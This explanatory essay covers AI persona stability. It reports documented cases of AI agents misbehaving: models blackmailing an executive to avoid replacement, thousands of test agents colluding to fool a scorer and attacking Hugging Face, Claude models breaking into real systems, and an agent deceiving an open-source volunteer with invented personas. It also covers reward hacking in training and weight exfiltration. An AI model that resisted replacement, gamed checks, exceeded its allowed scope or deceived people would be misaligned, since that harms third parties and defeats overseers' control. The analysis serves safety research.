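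The charity that wants a kinder chatbot faces a different risk, because it means to change only one trait but the training may change others too. For *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (June 2026), Cheung and Yang trained four small models on collections of empathetic conversations. One widely used collection raised the share of harmful requests that got past a Qwen model from 40% to 75%, and the share that got past a Mistral model from 60% to 88%.

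Making a model warmer didn't always make it easier to jailbreak. In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary chatbot answers to sound warmer, and training on these raised the jailbreak rate in only two of the four models. They then trained the models on conversations in which the user was blunt and sceptical and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down. All four became warmer and harder to jailbreak than the originals. Cheung and Yang attribute this to the friendly characters in most training conversations, who also go along with whatever the user wants, so a model learns the two habits together unless examples of warmth under pressure separate them.

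The size of the safety improvement is uncertain. The jailbreak test counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the paper's example of a warm refusal, the model apologises, says it doesn't quite understand a request about torture, and offers to help if the user explains further. The largest improvement was also in a Llama model that initially complied with 94% of harmful requests, so it had little safety training to preserve.

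Even so, both studies suggest that persona stability can be useful in an open-weight model. The defences against deliberate tampering failed mainly because an attacker could always pick another method. A school or charity wants to keep the safeguards, so it will pick a method that preserves them. It can use a KL penalty, compare the result with the original weights and start again if the character has changed. A developer could help by publishing a recommended training method and a persona test alongside the weights. Neither would slow down someone determined to misuse the model, but both would protect the people who use the adapted version.

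### Users who want someone else

Many people want a model to be something other than a helpful assistant. A novelist, for example, may want it to play a convincing murderer. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a paper on why people respond differently to chatbots, cites research in which some users treated an AI companion as a game, others as a mirror for self-reflection and others as a meaningful bond. These users would have good reason to object if persona stability meant that everyone got the same polite assistant.

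Many users who mean no harm also want a stable persona, but with a different character. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study in which people who were emotionally dependent on Replika, a companion app, reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. An operator can therefore hurt people by correcting a persona as well as by letting it drift.

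A model can also hold its position so firmly that it stops being useful. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent each of 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day. The simulated user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and he progressed from odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some of them about the AI. Four trained raters judged how each model understood his state and how it responded.

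Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating him as a clinical case on day 3, advised him to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days, and offered very little emotional support. The researchers call this premature medicalisation. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognised a clinical problem. Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognised it and were comforting, but never suggested that he take a break from them. Claude Opus 4.5 was supportive while also advising a break on 23 days.

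The ranking of models may not be reliable, because each model had only one conversation and the raters often disagreed about emotional support. The fixed script also obscures the main drawback of rigidity. The simulated user sent his next message whatever the model replied, but a real person who felt dismissed on day 3 might have moved to a chatbot that agreed with him.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by fixing a model's values and letting users choose its manner. A user could pick the name, humour, warmth and backstory. The model would still admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asked, decline to confirm delusions and respond properly to talk of suicide. The sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama still refused harmful requests, which suggests that this is feasible. OpenAI promised a choice of several default personalities when it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

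Fiction is a harder case because a story can be used to justify almost anything. When a user in *DelusionEval* discussed AI sentience, a Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the narrative it was "alive" through the user's love. That would be harmless for someone enjoying a romance, but this transcript came from a person who had suffered delusions.

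A developer could train the model to step out of the story when the user seems to believe it, for instance by making real plans around it, and to resume once the user clearly understands that it is fiction. The model will sometimes interrupt a novelist needlessly and sometimes miss a person in trouble. Companion services could also give users notice before changing a character, and keep the old version available for a while if it isn't harmful.

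The list of fixed values should probably be short. Sharma and colleagues warn that even a well-intentioned AI can disempower users by substituting its own value judgements for theirs. A model that won't confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them protects that user's understanding of the facts, but it goes too far if it also insists on telling them whether to forgive their sister.

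## Does a stable persona matter when a model acts on its own?

Someone chatting with a model can read each answer before acting on it. An agent is a model that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It acts as it goes, and people may not look at what it did until it has finished. AI companies run large numbers of agents to write code, do research and test new models.

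Persona stability ought to matter most when a model acts on its own. When a developer runs its own model, no outsider edits the weights, and the developer wants to keep the trained character. People can't approve each of several thousand steps or write instructions for every situation, so what an agent does in an unforeseen situation depends heavily on its dispositions.

Small faults also become more serious in longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of doing something it clearly shouldn't. The chance of at least one such act is about 0.2% over a 20-step conversation, but about 39% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) over a 5,000-step task. Real steps aren't independent, but the example shows how a model could seem steady in conversation and still fail often in long tasks, without any change in its character. To bring the risk of the long task down to 0.2%, its developer would have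 to cut the chance of failure at each step by a factor of about 250.

### Blackmail at an invented company

Before 2026, the best-known evidence came from staged scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Instructions forbidding such behaviour made it rarer but didn't stop it.

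Nobody had asked these models to play a villain. In their written reasoning, they often admitted that blackmail was wrong but still treated it as the best way to protect the goal. However, the scenario was contrived, with a secret placed in plain view and few other options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55.1% of the time) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5%).

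### The attack on Hugging Face

A year later, agents attacked real targets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, and an automatic scorer decided whether it had passed. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

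OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that compromised part of the site's production systems.

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither was a helpful-only model. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most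 of them, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They warn that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint, and could have misled them without their noticing.

The agents wanted a passing mark. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. Much of their joint work went into ways of fooling the scorer, and they turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. The investigators had an AI classify the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

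| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer in about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or other agents' attempts in about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The agents were also mistaken about the scorer, which never read transcripts. They could have gotten full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

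### In character or out of it?

On this evidence, the agents were pursuing a goal and had not taken on a hostile character. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nothing in METR's account resembles the broad malice of emergent misalignment, although its investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

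Some agents still showed scruples, but inconsistently. One agent, working from a computer that the group had broken into, considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the others for consent, and dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. Another agent refused to take part in the attack at all. A third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

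These were exceptions. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this very rarely stopped them. One agent noted this but carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit particular flaws, and it instructed each agent to use only the flaw specified. It used the scorer to check this. The agents disregarded the purpose and the instructions and kept pursuing the score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks. A good assistant reports the problem when it can't do what its user asked, so in this respect the agents had abandoned the assistant's character.

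The agents had kept much of the persona's manner. They thanked each other, credited each other's work and apologised for false alarms. In the earlier forged-passport example, a model could start complying without changing its friendly tone. The same seems to have happened here on a much larger scale, and someone who judged the agents' character by their style would have missed it.

Many agents also began to act for the group. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments likely to make them fail, because the results would be useful to others. "We should obey collective", one wrote. This looks more like a new persona than the cheating does, but it may have come from ordinary training. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool for dividing up work, and it thinks the agents, which nobody had assigned to work together, extended this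 habit to a channel they had found for themselves.

Of the 533 active agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, the team soon persuaded over 90% to join in. The experiments on the Assistant Axis had found that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest message it receives, and here those messages came from other agents. But the models in those experiments stayed close to their default persona while coding, and these agents did similar work for days. Activation capping acts only when a model moves away from that default, so it might never have been triggered. This is a guess, because none of the published accounts reports measuring the agents' activations.

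### Three breaches and a false belief

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public service.

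Claude's task in each run was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, it did have access. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it came to recognise that the systems were real, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them.
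- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the system had no connection with the exercise, and it stopped.

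Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the prompt had given Claude a false picture of its situation. This interpretation favors Anthropic, but the facts partly support it. Breaking into fictional computers is harmless, and the prompt did not list any off-limits targets.

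The excuse is weaker for Opus 4.7, which knew it had reached real systems. Mythos 5's mistake was also convenient, because its conclusion allowed it to continue. A person who suspected they were about to infect strangers' computers would want better evidence than an unexpected date. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

An agent that believes nothing is real can behave better or worse as a result. In the blackmail experiments, Opus 4 behaved much better when it stated that it was in a test, perhaps because it had recognised a test of its ethics. In the hacking exercises, the same belief made an attack seem permissible. A model with a stable persona would have to behave similarly in both cases, or at least be cautious when it isn't sure which case it is in.

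Only the newest of the three models stopped. This may not mean that newer models are generally better at stopping, because Anthropic points out that these were three separate accidents, not a controlled comparison. The research model also encountered a different and perhaps clearer sign that its target was real.

### Deceiving a stranger

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, and the most serious case involved deceiving a person.

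Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), taking 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs (3%), taking the other two. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a project volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour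 against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its task and that its deception was a by-product. As at OpenAI, the difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also exceeded that scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks aren't the whole explanation. AISI can't tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

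The model used the invented people as disguises, so they aren't evidence that it had lost its own persona. It stopped being honest but remained diligent, and even became more so. Whether it acted "in character" has no single answer, because a persona is a bundle of traits that usually support each other but can conflict on a hard task. In these incidents, the model usually put finishing the task first.

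### Does character training carry over to long tasks?

One could reply that these agents did not stay in character, because the assistant's character should have included staying within bounds. If a model refuses to help a stranger with a cyberattack but carries one out when its own task gets difficult, its persona holds only in conversation. On this view, the persona was never stable in the sense that matters, and the incidents show how valuable a stable one would be.

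This is right about what developers should aim for, but it leaves open whether character training can achieve it. The evidence on that is thin and mostly indirect.

AISI had assumed that good behaviour would carry over. It hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. At least for Mythos 5, that assumption was wrong. Recent Claude models decline most openly harmful requests in conversation, so there is a wide gap between how they respond to such requests and how one of them acted on its own.

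After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that customers get, instead of the plainer set-up used for research. A good system prompt can evidently make an agent behave much better. But if it makes that much difference, the good behaviour isn't firmly part of the model, and the model will show a different character when a researcher leaves the prompt out.

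A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough, because one agent can open the way for others. If a company launches 10,000 agents and 10% of them would break into something they shouldn't, the reduction lowers that number from 1,000 to 10. At Hugging Face, a single agent found the first way in, and hundreds of others followed within hours.

Direct tests of character training have mostly used conversation. Maiya and colleagues, for example, tested whether their personas survived attempts to break them and showed in later answers, but not whether a loving or sarcastic model behaved differently in a long task. Character training can affect how models perform tasks, sometimes for the worse. The helpful-only models with the most coherent character were also the most inclined to underperform on purpose.

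OpenAI doesn't seem to expect conversational training to be enough. It plans to add material on unauthorised access and destructive actions to pre-training, and to penalise such behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. Anthropic also says it will train more on the kind of behaviour Mythos 5 showed.

A more informative experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give character training to a copy of a model, then set both versions impossible tasks in a sealed environment with a tempting way to cheat. They could then add messages from other agents that had already cheated. They wouldn't need a large company's cooperation, because the recipe for character training is public and open-weight models can now do long tasks.

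Simpler measures might make persona stability less urgent, and they are a reason not to rely on persona alone. OpenAI says it has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and that this would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says that its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. At AISI, ordinary security monitoring caught the agent, and a careful volunteer rejected its code.

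But developers switch some of these measures off to find out what a model can do, which made all three test incidents possible. People also misjudge warnings. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using a shared service to exchange messages and move around the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. An agent's own restraint helps when another safeguard has failed, and it matters most in a model that is good at finding gaps in safeguards. AISI concludes that testers' containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

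### When training rewards the wrong habits

The research model behind the attack on Hugging Face had learned to cheat before July. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time directly. The training system counted this as success and rewarded it, which made similar behaviour more likely.

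Such incidents can teach a model to look for another route when one is blocked. They also strengthen persistence, which OpenAI wants in a model that does long tasks. The company found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked and the harder their task was. This is consistent with the earlier calculations, in which more steps mean more chances to overstep, but also with a gradual change in character.

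By July, the research model probably already had the dispositions that led to the attack. Keeping them stable would have preserved the fault, just as greater stability would have made GPT-4o's flattery more consistent. A developer may train a model to fit a good description of the character it wants, then weaken that character by rewarding results. Protecting the persona from the developer's own later training is a separate task from protecting it against users, and may matter more for agents.

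Developers might keep a persona stable with the KL penalty used in ordinary fine-tuning, which discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier, well-behaved version. But a long task requires behaviour that the earlier version never learned, so a strong penalty would also hold back the skills the developer wants. Finding and removing rewards for cheating addresses the cause more directly, although OpenAI admits that it can't guarantee that every task in a huge training run is solvable as intended.

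This account of the training comes from OpenAI, and METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR has argued that independent investigators should examine this question, including whether misbehaviour traces back to particular training runs. An outside check would matter because a company can fix a few faulty training exercises much more easily than a general tendency to value results over instructions.

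### Stripped agents and stolen weights

Training its own agents well doesn't help a developer control agents that other people run. OpenAI warns that attackers will deliberately build groups of agents like the one that formed by accident, and considers this a credible near-term threat. Attackers could do this without first setting an impossible task, by using an open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests, such as the abliterated version of GLM-5.3 that took part in every attack Anthropic asked it to.

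Persona stability could even help such an attacker. The agents at OpenAI wasted a lot of effort on misunderstandings, false alarms and conflicting orders, and some crashed their own machines. Someone directing a group of agents would want each to keep to its role and follow orders for days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing time to run for days. Few criminals could pay for that, which gives some protection for now.

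A thief who copied a closed model's weights could change its character as easily as anyone can change an open-weight model's. For the thief, the lag L between open and closed models would also fall to zero, which would raise e to 1 in the earlier formula, e = 2^(−L/T). Refusals on the closed service would then avert much less of the harm the thief could do.

Computer security makes it harder to copy a closed model out of the operator's systems, and the size of the files helps. A closed model as large as Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take 14 days, leaving much more time to detect it. OpenAI's new controls include restrictions on outgoing connections and monitoring for unusual volumes of data. AISI discovered its own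 incident through an unusual transfer of data.

An agent that can break out of a test environment makes this kind of theft more plausible, whether or not a person directs it. Anthropic reports that Claude didn't copy itself out in any of the company's three incidents. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and had removed its own researchers' access to it.
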